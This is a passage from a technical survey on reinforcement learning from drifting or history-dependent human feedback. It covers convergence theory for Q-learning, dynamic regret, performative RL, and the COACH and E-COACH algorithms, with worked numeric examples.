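The method was tested on ratings from 1,500 people, with artificial changes to some users' preferences. With moderate drift, it scored 4.0 points higher than a system that always chose the response with the highest predicted rating, and 3 to 10 points higher than methods that forget everything at the same rate. A model that stopped learning before the change scored 0.480, which was worse than choosing at random (0.537).

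The forgetting may be less selective than it seems, since about 40 percent of interactions triggered it, and many of these were probably ordinary noise. The network also retrains periodically on recent data, so some of its forgetting still depends on age. The system only predicts immediate ratings, so the experiment provides little evidence about the much larger lag at high discount factors.

Other recent work tries to adapt without retraining. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) describes a model that infers a person's current reward function from a few of their comparisons, supplied as part of its input. According to the paper's theory, no amount of data on choices alone is enough for this, but adding response times can make it possible. A fast choice, for instance, may indicate a strong preference.

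Whatever the method, the agent needs feedback after it acts. A proof in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) covers a simple case in which preferences switch suddenly and one piece of feedback reveals the new correct action, though people's ratings are rarely that informative. In this case, an agent that updates after its first mistake makes mistakes in proportion to the number of switches, while one that ignores feedback can keep making them for as long as it runs.

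### Stabilising the ratings

A program can try to correct ratings for a trainer's changing standard instead of making the learner follow it. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"*, first measured how much ratings of the same behaviour change. They asked 90 online workers to rate 200 short clips of a robot trying to press a button, without saying that the second hundred clips were identical to the first. Half the workers chose "good" or "bad", and half gave a number from 0 to 10.

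Feedback changed significantly between the two halves for 27 of the 45 people who gave numbers and 15 of the 45 who chose "good" or "bad". The robot didn't improve, so these changes weren't a response to its progress. Across both groups, 48 people became noticeably more generous and 26 became stricter, so trainers' standards don't always rise over time.

Among people who gave numeric ratings, Yu and colleagues counted changes of more than half a point in the average rating. A half-point change spread evenly over 100 clips is 0.005 per rating. With α = 0.1, the error would settle at 0.05 for a myopic learner and at 5 for a learner with γ = 0.9. A steady rating of 5 has a value of 50 at γ = 0.9, so the second learner's estimate would be off by about 10 percent.

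People's answers were also very noisy. People repeated their exact number only 25 percent of the time, though they came within two points 78 percent of the time. Those who chose "good" or "bad" repeated their answer 76 percent of the time.

STEADY, a method by Yu and colleagues, sorts each person's ratings into a "good" group and a "bad" group. It splits the first 20 ratings at their average, then puts each new rating into whichever group keeps the two groups furthest apart. Ratings near the boundary count for less than those far from it. This lets a program learn from someone who only gives ratings from 6 to 10, for whom a 6 may mean "bad".

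A separate TAMER agent was trained on each person's feedback and tested on the real robot, where scores could range from −50 to 14. Agents trained with STEADY scored 5.12 points higher on average than those trained on the raw numbers, and 4.22 higher than those trained on "good" or "bad" labels.

STEADY also scored 6.07 points higher than a method that compared each rating with the average of the last 20, although a moving average should follow drift better than STEADY, which keeps old ratings in its groups. A moving average also labels some ratings as bad even when all the recent behaviour was good. In a session of about half an hour, this mislabelling may do more harm than drift. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study changes over longer periods.

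*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) compares only ratings given close together in a session. It uses recorded ratings from 50 people who had watched agents play three visual games for five or ten minutes each. Each run of ten consecutive ratings, covering about five seconds, yields 45 comparisons, one for every pair. Two ratings that differ by less than 5 percent of the scale count as a tie. A reward model trained on the comparisons then guides the agent after the person has left.

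The method works as long as the trainer's standard barely changes within five seconds. The agent's policy won't change much in that time either, so it should also help when praise depends on how well the agent usually behaves. But the program never directly compares the clumsy behaviour at the start of a session with the skilled behaviour at the end. The reward model has to connect them through behaviour that appears in both periods, and there may be little of that if the agent learns quickly.

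Ji and Chen report that their comparisons work better than predicting the raw ratings when the feedback is good. A version that combines the reward models of many people also works well with poorer feedback, and in the more complex games it beats rewards designed by experts. Their evidence that standards drift is weaker. They show that similar behaviour often received very different ratings, but their plots don't show when people gave those ratings, so drift can't be distinguished from random inconsistency.

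## What happens to convergence guarantees

The standard proof that Q-learning converges to the correct values requires step sizes that shrink towards zero. As they shrink, new ratings change the value estimates less and less, so the agent adapts more slowly when the trainer's ratings change. A constant step size lets the agent keep adapting, but its estimates never settle and the proof no longer applies.

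Q-learning stores a value for every action in every state and updates it after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Unlike the TD update, the Q-learning update uses the maximum value over the next actions, as if the agent will take the best one. Q-learning can therefore learn the values of the best policy while the agent follows a different one, such as choosing at random.

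### The standard theorem

In 2018, Majeed and Hutter, in *On Q-learning Convergence for Non-Markov Decision Processes*, set out the usual conditions before relaxing one of them. The environment is an MDP with finitely many states and actions, and the rewards are bounded. The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the step sizes for each state and action satisfy

Σ α = ∞ and Σ α² < ∞

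The first sum lets the estimates move far enough to correct any starting values, however bad. The second makes random errors average out. Step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on satisfy both conditions, while a constant step size satisfies only the first. Under these conditions, the estimates converge with probability 1 to Q*, the action values of the best policy.

A human trainer can meet the condition on bounded rewards, since a rating slider has a minimum and a maximum, but can't provide the infinitely many ratings the theorem requires. The theorem also gives no rate of convergence, so it is little help in predicting what an afternoon of training will achieve, even with an ideal trainer. For example, with one state, one action, a perfectly consistent trainer, γ = 0.9 and step sizes of 1/k, each update multiplies the error by 1 − 0.1/k. Halving the initial error then takes about 530 updates,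 and removing 90 percent of it takes about five billion.

### Where the proof breaks

The proof rewrites each update as

Q ← (1 − α)Q + α(FQ + w)

Here F is the *Bellman operator*, which turns a table of values into the expected targets, E[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)]. The noise w is the actual target minus the expected one. The proof relies on the noise averaging to zero whatever has happened so far, so that its effects cancel out. It also relies on F bringing any table closer to Q*, multiplying the largest error by at most γ.

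If the trainer's reward rule changes, the operator F changes with it. Each version of F still pulls the estimates towards a fixed point, but the fixed point moves. Majeed and Hutter rely on a result by Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis that allows a different operator at every step, as long as all of them pull the estimates towards the same Q*. So the proof requires Q* to stay fixed, which is a slightly weaker condition than a fixed reward rule.

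History-dependent reward affects a different part of the convergence argument. Suppose again that the wall robot's trainer gives 2 for pressing the button after a prompt approach and 1 after a slow one. If F uses the average reward of 1.5, the noise averages +0.5 after a prompt approach and −0.5 after a slow one, so it no longer averages to zero given the past. If F uses the correct expectation for each history, the noise does average to zero, but there are now two operators with different fixed points. *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Environments* (2022) keeps the usual operator and puts the discrepancy in a separate offset term.

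The cost of shrinking step sizes is easiest to see with γ = 0. If α = 1/k, the estimate is the plain average of all the ratings so far. If the reward falls by c per step, the average of the first k rewards is the first reward minus c(k − 1)/2, while the current reward is the first reward minus c(k − 1). The estimate is therefore too high by

c(k − 1)/2

With c = 0.001, the error is about 0.05 after 100 ratings and 0.5 after 1,000, and it keeps growing as long as the reward keeps falling. A constant step size of 0.1 would keep the error at about 0.01. Other shrinking step sizes only slow the growth. For example, α = 1/k^0.6 also satisfies both conditions of the theorem, and its error is only about 0.06 after 1,000 ratings, but that error also grows without bound.

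### If the trainer settles down

A bounded reward can't fall without limit, and many trainers may eventually reach a final standard. In *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments*, Kara and Yüksel (2023) prove a theorem covering rewards that settle like this, although they were mainly interested in dependence on history. With step sizes of about 1/k, where k counts the visits to a state and action, Q-learning converges if the running average of the reward and the frequencies of the next states both converge for each state and action. The limit is the Q* of an MDP built from those long-run averages.

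If the trainer's rule approaches a final rule, the average ratings approach the ones that final rule would give, so Q-learning ends up with the right values. But the old ratings lose their influence slowly. Suppose the reward in the example above stops falling at the 500th rating. The error is then 0.25, and reducing it to 0.01 takes about 12,000 more ratings.

Even if a trainer changes less and less often, the average rating may never settle, and then the theorem doesn't apply. For example, a trainer who gives 1 when generous and 0 when strict might be generous for one rating, strict for two, generous for four, strict for eight, and so on. The average then swings between one third and two thirds forever.

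The theorem applies to a trainer who is generous every morning and strict every afternoon, but it isn't much use, because convergence only means that the estimate stops changing. Here the estimate converges to 0.5, which is wrong in both the morning and the afternoon.

Human trainers may well settle down, but the experiments described earlier were too short to show whether they do.

### If the trainer keeps changing

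When there is no final rule, it makes more sense to ask how much reward the agent loses along the way. *Dynamic regret* adds up this loss over K episodes:

D-Regret(K) = Σₖ [ Vₖ* − Vₖ(πₖ) ]

Here Vₖ* is the best expected return under the reward rule of episode k, and Vₖ(πₖ) is the expected return of the policy the agent used. Ordinary *static* regret compares the agent with the best single policy across all episodes. Suppose a trainer gives a reward of 1 for fetching a ball in each of the first 50 episodes and 1 for fetching a stick in each of the next 50. A dog that always fetches the ball has a static regret of zero, because no fixed choice would have earned more than 50, but its dynamic regret is 50.

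Fei, Yang and colleagues (2020) prove bounds on dynamic regret in *Dynamic Regret of Policy Optimization in Non-stationary Environments*. They cite human trainers as a motivation, since a person's rewards can depend on the stage of training and how fast the robot is improving.

The bounds depend on a *variation budget*, P_T, which sums the changes in the best policy from one episode to the next over all of training. If the best action changes in one state, the budget grows by 2, because the old action's probability falls from 1 to 0 and the new action's rises from 0 to 1. Halving every reward adds nothing to the budget, because the best policy stays the same.

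With T steps in total, and ignoring factors such as the number of states, the bound on dynamic regret grows as follows:

| Total change in the best policy | Growth of the bound | Average regret per step |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | √T | Goes to zero |
| Moderate | T^(2/3) × P_T^(1/3) | Goes to zero if P_T grows more slowly than T |
| In proportion to the number of episodes | T | May never shrink |

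In a long training run, even a single switch of the best action exceeds the limit for "almost none". After one switch, cutting the average regret to a tenth takes about 1,000 times as many steps, compared with 100 times as many if the best policy never changes. In the middle row, the average regret halves if the trainer changes their mind an eighth as often.

The algorithm, POWER, makes actions with high estimated values more likely after every episode. From time to time it restarts, setting its value estimates to zero and its policy to random. It keeps its counts of which states follow which actions, since the theory assumes that only the reward changes. The larger P_T is, the more often the algorithm restarts, so someone has to supply P_T or an upper limit on it beforehand. A trainer is unlikely to know how often they will change their mind. (Another assumption, that similar policies lead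 to similar next states, is harmless. As the paper defines it, it always holds.)

The larger problem is that the environment in this setting shows the agent the whole reward function, including the rewards for actions it didn't take. In a grid with 30 squares and four actions, that is 120 numbers at every step, whereas a trainer gives at most one rating. Fei and colleagues suggest treating the time between two human rewards as an episode, which leaves even less information per episode.

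A reward model could supply the missing rewards, since it predicts one for every action. The theorem would then bound regret in *predicted* reward, but the agent could still do badly if the predictions were out of date.

Some older algorithms need only the rewards the agent receives. According to Fei and colleagues, a method by Ortner and colleagues has a regret bound of about B^(1/3) × T^(2/3), where B is the total change in rewards and transitions and T is the number of steps. If only the rewards change, by c at every step, B is cT and the bound is c^(1/3) × T. With c = 0.001, that is 0.1 per step before multiplying by constants that may be large. The bound per step does not shrink over time, but it is smaller for a trainer who changes slowly. This result is probably the closest match to a drifting trainer, although it still assumes that each rating depends only on the current state, the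 action and the time.

Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, treat inconsistent feedback as corruption. They assume that the true reward never changes and that an adversary reverses at most C of the trainer's K comparisons, and their regret bound includes a penalty proportional to C. This suits a trainer who sometimes presses the wrong key. If a trainer changes their mind halfway through, however, a large share of the later comparisons may count as reversed, in which case the penalty grows in proportion to K. The regret would also still compare the agent with the best policy for the trainer's old preference, not their new one.

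### If ratings depend on history

Kara and Yüksel's theorem also covers a trainer whose rule is fixed but depends on events the state leaves out. If the agent follows one fixed exploring policy throughout training, Q-learning finds the policy that is best under the average ratings for each state and action. That policy is sometimes also the best one for the trainer.

For example, suppose the wall robot chooses at random between waiting and approaching whenever it is far away, so that pressing the button again earns 1.5 on average. With γ = 0.9, Q-learning estimates the value of approaching as 1 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 2.35 and of waiting as 0.9 × 2.35 = 2.12. A prompt approach is worth 2.8, so the estimate is too low, but the robot still learns to approach promptly, as the trainer wants.

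Now suppose the trainer wants the robot to look before it moves, and gives a reward of 3 for pressing after a wait but only 1 after a prompt approach. The average reward for pressing is 2, so Q-learning values approaching at 2.8 and waiting at 2.52, and the robot again learns to approach promptly. That policy earns 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, while waiting once first would earn 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 3 = 3.33. Training longer or changing the mixture of waiting and approaching won't correct the error, because the robot has to remember whether it has waited to learn the better policy.

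Majeed and Hutter prove that Q-learning converges to the true optimal values if and only if each action has the same optimal value across all histories that lead to the same state. The rewards and the next states may still depend on history.

In one of their examples, the agent sees two states, but each covers two hidden situations. With γ = 0.9, the visible states are worth about 4.74 and 5.26. In the first state, one hidden situation gives no reward and always leads to the second state, so its value is 0.9 × 5.26 ≈ 4.74. The other gives a reward of 0.24 and leads to either state with equal probability, so its value is 0.24 + 0.9 × 5 ≈ 4.74. The higher expected future value in the first situation exactly offsets its lower reward, so one table entry is correct for both. Q-learning found the right values in their simulations.

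A trainer would meet this condition only by making up later for every reward withheld now, which seems unlikely. But this is a condition for learning correct values, and a policy can be good without them. For example, the robot whose trainer prefers a prompt approach still learns the best policy, even though the trainer doesn't meet the condition.

A little memory often helps even when it doesn't make the process Markov. Kara and Yüksel simulate a machine that breaks down when a disturbance occurs. The disturbance continues into the next step 60 percent of the time, and repairs fail while it lasts. If Q-learning's input is only whether the machine works now, it learns to repair the machine whenever it is broken, at a discounted cost of about 1.66. If the input also includes whether the machine worked one step earlier, it learns to wait until the machine has been broken for two steps, and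 the cost falls to about 1.59.

With a longer memory, the remaining loss depends on how much events before the remembered window still affect the hidden state, and Kara and Yüksel give a bound on the loss that shrinks as this influence fades. A window of a few steps should therefore be enough for late key presses, but not for a trainer whose annoyance affects their feedback for hours. *Approximate information state based convergence analysis of recurrent Q-learning* (Seyedsalehi, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2023) similarly shows that tabular Q-learning converges for agents that compress their history into a summary, but that the quality of the result depends on the summary.

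These theorems require hidden influences on the trainer to recur, so that the agent encounters each of them in stable proportions. Passing irritation might meet this condition, but fatigue over a single session doesn't, because it only increases.

A fixed exploring policy is also awkward when a person is watching, because the agent updates its value table without visibly improving, and trainers find random behaviour hard to judge. If the agent instead chooses actions using what it has learned, the averages shift as its behaviour changes. Majeed and Hutter cite a result by Perkins and Pendrith that a stable point still exists if the policy changes smoothly with the values. However, an agent at that point may receive much less reward than one that keeps switching its behaviour abruptly.

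### If the trainer responds to the policy

When reward depends on how the agent usually behaves, even the word "optimal" becomes ambiguous. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two meanings. A policy is *performatively stable* if it is the best policy for the reward rule that it provokes. A policy is *performatively optimal* if it earns the most once the response is taken into account. (In their framework, a policy can also change which states follow which actions.)

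Suppose a robot can either wave or approach the wall. Waving always earns 0.4. Approaching earns 1 − p, where p is the fraction of the time the robot approaches, because the trainer gradually gets used to it.

| How often the robot approaches | Reward for approaching | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0 | 0 |
| 60 percent of the time (stable) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 30 percent of the time (optimal) | 0.7 | 0.49 |

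When the robot approaches 60 percent of the time, both actions earn 0.4, so it can't gain by changing its behaviour unless the trainer's response changes too. At 30 percent, approaching earns more than waving, but approaching more often would reduce the praise. The optimal policy therefore limits how often the robot approaches so that the trainer keeps praising it. If the trainer wanted the robot to approach every time, neither policy achieves that.

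The outcome is different if the trainer's ratings are pure advantages. As explained earlier, feedback based on a policy π gives any other policy μ a value of V^μ − V^π. A policy is therefore stable only if no other policy does better at the trainer's task. But if the trainer's ratings adjust to each policy, every policy earns V^π − V^π = 0, so even the worst is performatively optimal. For this kind of trainer, a learner should look for a stable policy and ignore the total reward.

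The standard Q-learning theorem may even apply to such a trainer. If the agent follows one fixed exploring policy, the trainer gets used to it and the shaping result applies. Q-learning then converges to values that identify the best policy for the task, provided the agent discounts the future as the trainer does. However, the agent must not act on what it learns until training is over, because the trainer's standard will change if the agent's behavior improves. Real trainers also seem to apply an absolute standard, which can change which policy is best.

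The usual way to look for a stable policy is *repeated retraining*, which means using a policy, seeing how the rewards change, finding the best policy for the new rewards, and repeating. This process can cycle between policies without settling on one. If the robot always waves, approaching earns 1, so the retrained robot always approaches. Approaching then earns nothing, so the next retrained robot always waves.

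Mandal and colleagues add a penalty, with strength λ, for concentrating on a few states and actions. They prove that retraining then converges if the environment responds smoothly and λ is large enough. The required λ can be very large. In a grid with 30 states, with γ = 0.9 and rewards that change by at most 0.01 per unit of change in the agent's state and action frequencies, their formula requires a λ of about 394,000. With rewards of around 1, the learner would practically ignore the trainer and spread its visits evenly.

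In practice, a much smaller λ may be enough. In their grid-world simulations, a λ of 1 worked unless the response to the agent's policy was very abrupt. But those responses came from other programs, and a person who stops praising an action as soon as the agent has mastered it might be too abrupt. Someone who gets used to the action over several days might respond smoothly, but then the reward depends on earlier policies as well as the current one, which this theorem doesn't cover. Later work by Rank and colleagues extends the theory to environments that adjust gradually.

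In *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal (2026) drops the assumption of a smooth response by letting the agent use a mixture of policies. At the start of each episode, the agent picks one at random from all the policies it has produced during training. A mixture is stable if no single policy would earn more, on average, under the reward rules that the mixture's policies lead to. Mandal proves that a simple learning rule reaches stability up to an error that depends on how much the agent's policy changes the transitions. A trainer who only gives ratings doesn't change the transitions, so this error disappears.

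That result is encouraging, but the number of rounds it requires is a problem. With four actions, rewards between 0 and 1, and γ = 0.9, it takes about 6,900 rounds before the bound guarantees that no policy could gain more than 1, a tenth of the highest possible value. In every round, the trainer has to respond to a new policy, and the agent has to work out the value of every action in every state. The theorem also assumes that the environment responds only to the policy picked for the current episode. A trainer who remembers earlier episodes will respond to the mixture of policies as a whole, a case that Mandal explicitly excludes.

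Mandal and colleagues show that the loss from using a stable policy instead of an optimal one goes to zero as the environment's response gets weaker. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) extends both retraining and a bound on the distance between the two policies to problems with many states, provided that rewards and transitions follow a linear model.

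*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats stable policies as second best and seeks an algorithm that reaches the performatively optimal one. According to Mandal, such algorithms have guarantees only under extra conditions, such as a sufficiently dominant penalty term. Even if a human trainer met those conditions, the result might be unwelcome, as in the examples of the robot that rations its approaches and the system that converts Bob.

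## Using feedback to update the policy without a value function

A trainer whose praise fades as the agent improves causes trouble for a program that tries to collect praise, but less for one that treats each rating as a correction to its current behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) to treat ratings as corrections. It changes the policy directly after each rating and stores neither values nor a reward model.

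### From actor-critic to COACH

In an actor-critic method, the actor is a policy with adjustable parameters θ, and the critic is a value function. After each step, the critic computes the TD error, r + γV(s′) − V(s), which is positive if the step went better than V predicted. If V is accurate, the average TD error for an action is its advantage. The actor makes the action more or less likely in proportion to the TD error.

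If trainers already rate actions by their advantage, the agent doesn't need a critic. COACH puts the feedback f where the TD error was:

θ ← θ + α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here π(s, a) is the probability of the action the agent took, and the gradient ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which to change θ to raise that probability. Dividing by π(s, a) corrects for common actions getting more ratings than rare ones.

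As an invented example, take the wall robot when it is far away. It has one preference number for approaching, θ_A, and one for waiting, θ_W, and it approaches with probability

p = e^θ_A / (e^θ_A + e^θ_W)

When the trainer rates an approach, the update adds αf(1 − p) to θ_A and subtracts the same amount from θ_W. If both preferences start at 0, p is 0.5. With α = 0.5, a reward of +1 moves the preferences to 0.25 and −0.25, and p rises to 0.62. If the next approach earns only 0.2, p still rises, to 0.64. In TAMER, a reward that small could have made approaching less likely. A lack of feedback counts as f = 0 and leaves the preferences unchanged.

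Averaged over both actions, θ_A changes by αp(1 − p)(f_A − f_W) per step, where f_A and f_W are the average ratings for approaching and waiting. Only the difference between the ratings matters, so COACH copes with several kinds of drift:

| Trainer | f_A | f_W | Average change in θ_A at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards approaching, ignores waiting | 1 | 0 | +0.125 |
| Ignores approaching, punishes waiting | 0 | −1 | +0.125 |
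| Generous to both | 2 | 1 | +0.125 |
| Like the first trainer, but responds half as often | 0.5 | 0 | +0.063 |
| Now prefers waiting | 0 | 1 | −0.125 |

These are averages, and a single session can go differently. The generous trainer makes waiting more likely every time the robot waits, so a run of bad luck can strengthen the wrong habit. The result also depends on the robot picking its actions at random. If it always took the more likely action, the generous trainer would only reinforce whatever the robot was already doing.

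The factor p(1 − p) is small when p is near 0 or 1, so a policy that strongly favors one action changes slowly. If the robot always takes the more likely action and the trainer punishes every approach with −1, bringing p down from 0.9 to 0.5 takes 11 punishments. From 0.99, it takes about 100. COACH has no old ratings to discard when a trainer changes their mind, but its policy can still be slow to change.

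### What the guarantee asks of the trainer

MacGlashan and colleagues derive their guarantee from a standard result on policy gradients. COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, if the average feedback for each action is

Q^π(s, a) − v(s)

where v(s) can be any number that doesn't depend on the action. Setting v to 0 gives Q itself, and setting it to V^π gives the advantage. The values are those of the task as the trainer sees it, under the agent's current policy π. So the feedback *has* to change as the agent improves, which is exactly what upsets a value function.

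MacGlashan and colleagues write that a trainer would need to "peer inside" the learner to give such feedback exactly. In practice, the trainer estimates V^π and Q^π by watching what the agent does. Errors in the estimate of Q^π can be serious, but errors in the estimate of V^π do no harm because they shift the ratings of all actions in a state equally.

Suppose the robot used to knock over a lamp whenever it got near the wall, which the trainer counts as −2. Approaching was then worth 1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8, compared with 0 for staying away. Someone else has since taught the robot to press the button, so approaching is now worth 2.8. A trainer who hasn't noticed the change will keep punishing the robot for approaching, so the robot will approach less often and the trainer will have fewer chances to notice.

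The evidence that people judge agents well is therefore less reassuring for COACH. Trainers of the virtual dog judged its overall ability well, but overall ability is closer to V^π, the part that COACH doesn't need. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) points out that researchers have paid more attention to how agents learn from feedback than to whether users can tell if their feedback improved a policy.

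### Delays and eligibility traces

Besides shifting each rating back by a fixed delay, the version of COACH for robots (Real-time COACH) keeps an *eligibility trace*, a fading record of recent actions, so that one rating can affect several of them:

e ← λe + ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

θ ← θ + α f e

With λ = 0, a rating affects only one action. With λ = 0.9, the preceding action also gets 90 percent as much credit, the one before that 81 percent, and so on.

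Looking at the same sum from the action's side, each action gets credit for

fₜ + λfₜ₊₁ + λ²fₜ₊₂ + …

This is a return with λ as the discount factor. COACH doesn't use a value function, but with a long trace it still adds up future feedback. If the feedback is exactly the advantage under the current policy, the later terms average to zero and only add noise. If the trainer praises nearly everything, the later terms don't average to zero, and the agent can again gain by walking in circles. The v(s) in the guarantee also no longer cancels, because an action affects which states come next.

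Bahrpeyma classifies TAMER as a method that replaces the reward and COACH as guidance that acts on the gradient. This distinction is weaker when the eligibility trace is long.

### Simulated trainers

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with Q-learning and TAMER in an 8 × 5 grid, where the agent had to reach a goal without crossing a row of bad cells. A program supplied the feedback, and each combination ran 99 times.

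| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward: +5 at the goal, −1 in bad cells | Learned well | Could fail | Poor with λ = 0, reasonable with λ = 0.9 |
| Correctness: also +1 for each correct action | Got stuck in loops | Best | Nearly as good |
| Advantage under the current policy | Mostly floundered; 14% of runs still did badly after 100 episodes | 29% of runs never improved | Best |

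In the last row, COACH receives feedback that no person could supply, because the program giving it knew the exact policy. The TAMER column is also hard to interpret. In the paper's update rule, TAMER adds α times the feedback to its prediction without first subtracting the prediction from the feedback. A small reward could never make that version unlearn a behaviour, so it differs from the TAMER that failed on the robot.

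### Five behaviours on a TurtleBot

A person gave the TurtleBot feedback of +1, +4 or −1 by pressing buttons on a game controller. The robot chose among five movements using features computed from its camera image.

| Behaviour | What the robot had to do | COACH | TAMER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push–pull | Approach the ball when far from it, back away when near | Learned | Learned |
| Hide | Back away from the ball when near, turn away when far | Learned | Learned |
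| Ball following | Go to the ball | Learned | Learned |
| Alternate | Go back and forth between ball and cylinder | Learned | Failed |
| Cylinder navigation | Go to the cylinder | Learned | Failed |

With COACH, each behaviour took two minutes or less to train, including the time to check that it worked. For cylinder navigation, the trainer used a method from animal training. The trainer first taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and then gave a single feedback of +4 to reinforce what it had done on the way.

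For +1 and −1, the trace used λ = 0.95, so an action lost half its credit in about half a second. For +4, it used λ = 0.9999, so at 33 milliseconds per step, an action from two minutes earlier would still get about 70 percent of the credit. TAMER spread each reward over a window of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, so it could not reinforce a whole journey. Its failure at cylinder navigation therefore has more to do with the length of the window than with how trainers mean their praise. Its failure at alternating, where it forgot earlier training, is better evidence for COACH.

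The robot also used a different update from the one with the guarantee, changing the preference for the chosen action directly "rather than by the gradient of the policy". In the two-action example, this would mean adding αf to θ_A after an approach and leaving θ_W alone. At p = 0.99 and α = 0.5, one punishment would lower θ_A by 0.5 instead of 0.005, which may help to explain why the robot learned so fast. But general praise no longer cancels out, because an extra reward of c for every action changes θ_A − θ_W by αc(2p − 1) per step on average, which strengthens whatever the robot already tends to do.

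The study shows that a person can train a robot quickly this way, even from camera images. It is only weak evidence that COACH is generally better than TAMER, because the only trainer was a co-author who knew how both algorithms worked and used techniques that suit COACH. A fair comparison would need several trainers who didn't know which algorithm they were training.

### Why original COACH can be suboptimal

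COACH gives a rating at the tenth step of an episode as much weight as one at the start. Shah and colleagues argue that it therefore ignores the discount factor, and they give an example with five states in a row. From the middle state, going left gives rewards of 4 and then 10, while going right gives 10 and then 0. Going left is worth 4 + 10γ and going right is worth 10, so left is better only if γ is above 0.6. If the trainer's feedback is the reward for each step, COACH goes left regardless of γ.

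This is true when the trace barely fades. COACH credits going left with 4 + 10λ, so with λ = 0.5 it would go right. But λ can't replace γ entirely, because the discounted objective also weights a decision at step t by γᵗ. Leaving out this weight matters most when states share parameters, as they did on the TurtleBot, because improving the policy in one state can then make it worse in another.

*Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota, 2019) proves that an update without the outer weight need not be the gradient of any function. In one constructed case, it drives the policy towards the worst possible behaviour even though every update equals its expected value. Shah and colleagues accept MacGlashan and colleagues' argument that original COACH converges under advantage feedback. But that argument assumes that the agent visits states with discounted frequencies, which a robot that runs continuously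 doesn't do.

This may not matter much to a trainer. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the update as a biased approximation to the *undiscounted* objective, partly because the discounted one rarely reflects what people want in episodic tasks. Few trainers have a particular γ in mind, so a policy that is suboptimal for γ = 0.9 may still suit them well.

### Episodic COACH and its theorems

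Shah and colleagues' variant, E-COACH (episodic COACH), drops λ and discounts the feedback by the number of steps since the episode began:

e ← e + ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

θ ← θ + α γᵗ f e

Feedback that arrives k steps after an action at step t has a weight of γᵗ⁺ᵏ = γᵗ × γᵏ. The first factor is the missing outer weight, and the second discounts feedback by its delay after the action. As a drawback, ratings late in an episode hardly count. With γ = 0.99 and the TurtleBot's 33-millisecond steps, a rating ten seconds into an episode would have about 5 percent of the effect of one at the start.

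Shah and colleagues give convergence proofs for three kinds of feedback.

**Reward feedback** is the task reward for the latest step. With this feedback, the expected update over an episode equals that of REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, so E-COACH converges to a local optimum or a saddle point (where the gradient is zero but some changes would still improve the policy). Shah and colleagues note that people don't typically give this kind of feedback.

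**Policy feedback** is 1 if the action matches the trainer's target policy and 0 if it doesn't. The proof first shows that if every best policy for the feedback is also best for the task, a policy close to one of them does nearly as well at the task. But it assumes that E-COACH gets close to a best policy, while the result for reward feedback promises only a local optimum or a saddle point. (The bound on the loss also needs a correction. It uses the size of values at the start state, when it should use the largest in any state. With γ = 0.9 and a single choice, worth 10 or 0, ten steps after the start, the loss can exceed the stated bound by about 43 percent.)

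The proof also adds up feedback over an endless run, so it can fail if reaching the goal ends the episode. For example, with γ = 0.9, a robot three steps from its goal earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 by going straight there. Stepping forward and back forever earns 1 on every other step, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26. If the trainer gave −1 for wrong steps, stepping back and forth would earn only about 0.53, which would remove this particular incentive.

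**Advantage feedback** is the easiest case, because the later ratings average to zero and the expected update is again the policy gradient.

### A policy that changes during the episode

The proofs assume that one policy chooses every action in an episode, but E-COACH updates the policy after every rating. The proofs therefore cover a version that accumulates its updates and applies them when the episode ends. The two versions should behave similarly if α is small enough, but Shah and colleagues don't bound the difference.

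Advantage feedback largely avoids this problem. If the trainer always judges an action against the policy that produced it, the action's expected advantage is zero whatever happened before. Earlier actions in the trace then receive no credit from it on average, even if the policy has changed since. But if the trainer is slow to notice improvement, the ratings average above zero, and the trace credits earlier actions with some of that praise whether or not they deserve it.

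Saving up the changes would match the proofs better, and it may also speed up learning. In *Experiments with Infinite-Horizon, Policy-Gradient Estimation*, Baxter, Bartlett and Weaver (2011) compared a very similar trace-based update, made at every step, with a method that holds the policy fixed while it estimates the gradient. On a three-state problem, the second method found a good policy about ten times faster. But it also used a more sophisticated search for the step size, so holding the policy fixed may not be the main reason. A human trainer might also not tolerate the delay. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* warns that trainers who see no effect from their feedback will become frustrated.

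Shah and colleagues also tested E-COACH, Q-learning and TAMER in a 10 × 10 grid, with ten runs of each and feedback from a program. E-COACH and Q-learning did well with all three kinds of feedback, while TAMER did badly with reward feedback and had difficulty with advantage feedback. So Q-learning, which uses a value function, did about as well as E-COACH, which doesn't, even with the kind of feedback on which Q-learning had failed in MacGlashan and colleagues' simulation. Shah and colleagues have no proof that Q-learning converges here, because the feedback and the policy keep changing each other, but they suggest that carefully reducing its step size might help. They didn't test the original COACH, so their comparison doesn't show whether the discounting added in E-COACH improves learning.

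### If the trainer changes the kind of feedback

Each of these proofs assumes one kind of feedback throughout. A trainer might start by marking actions right or wrong and later praise only improvements. If the change happens once, between episodes, E-COACH's current policy can serve as a new starting point, and the proof for the new kind of feedback applies from there. Q-learning would still have values learned from the old ratings, which may be on a different scale. The theorems don't cover a trainer who keeps switching.

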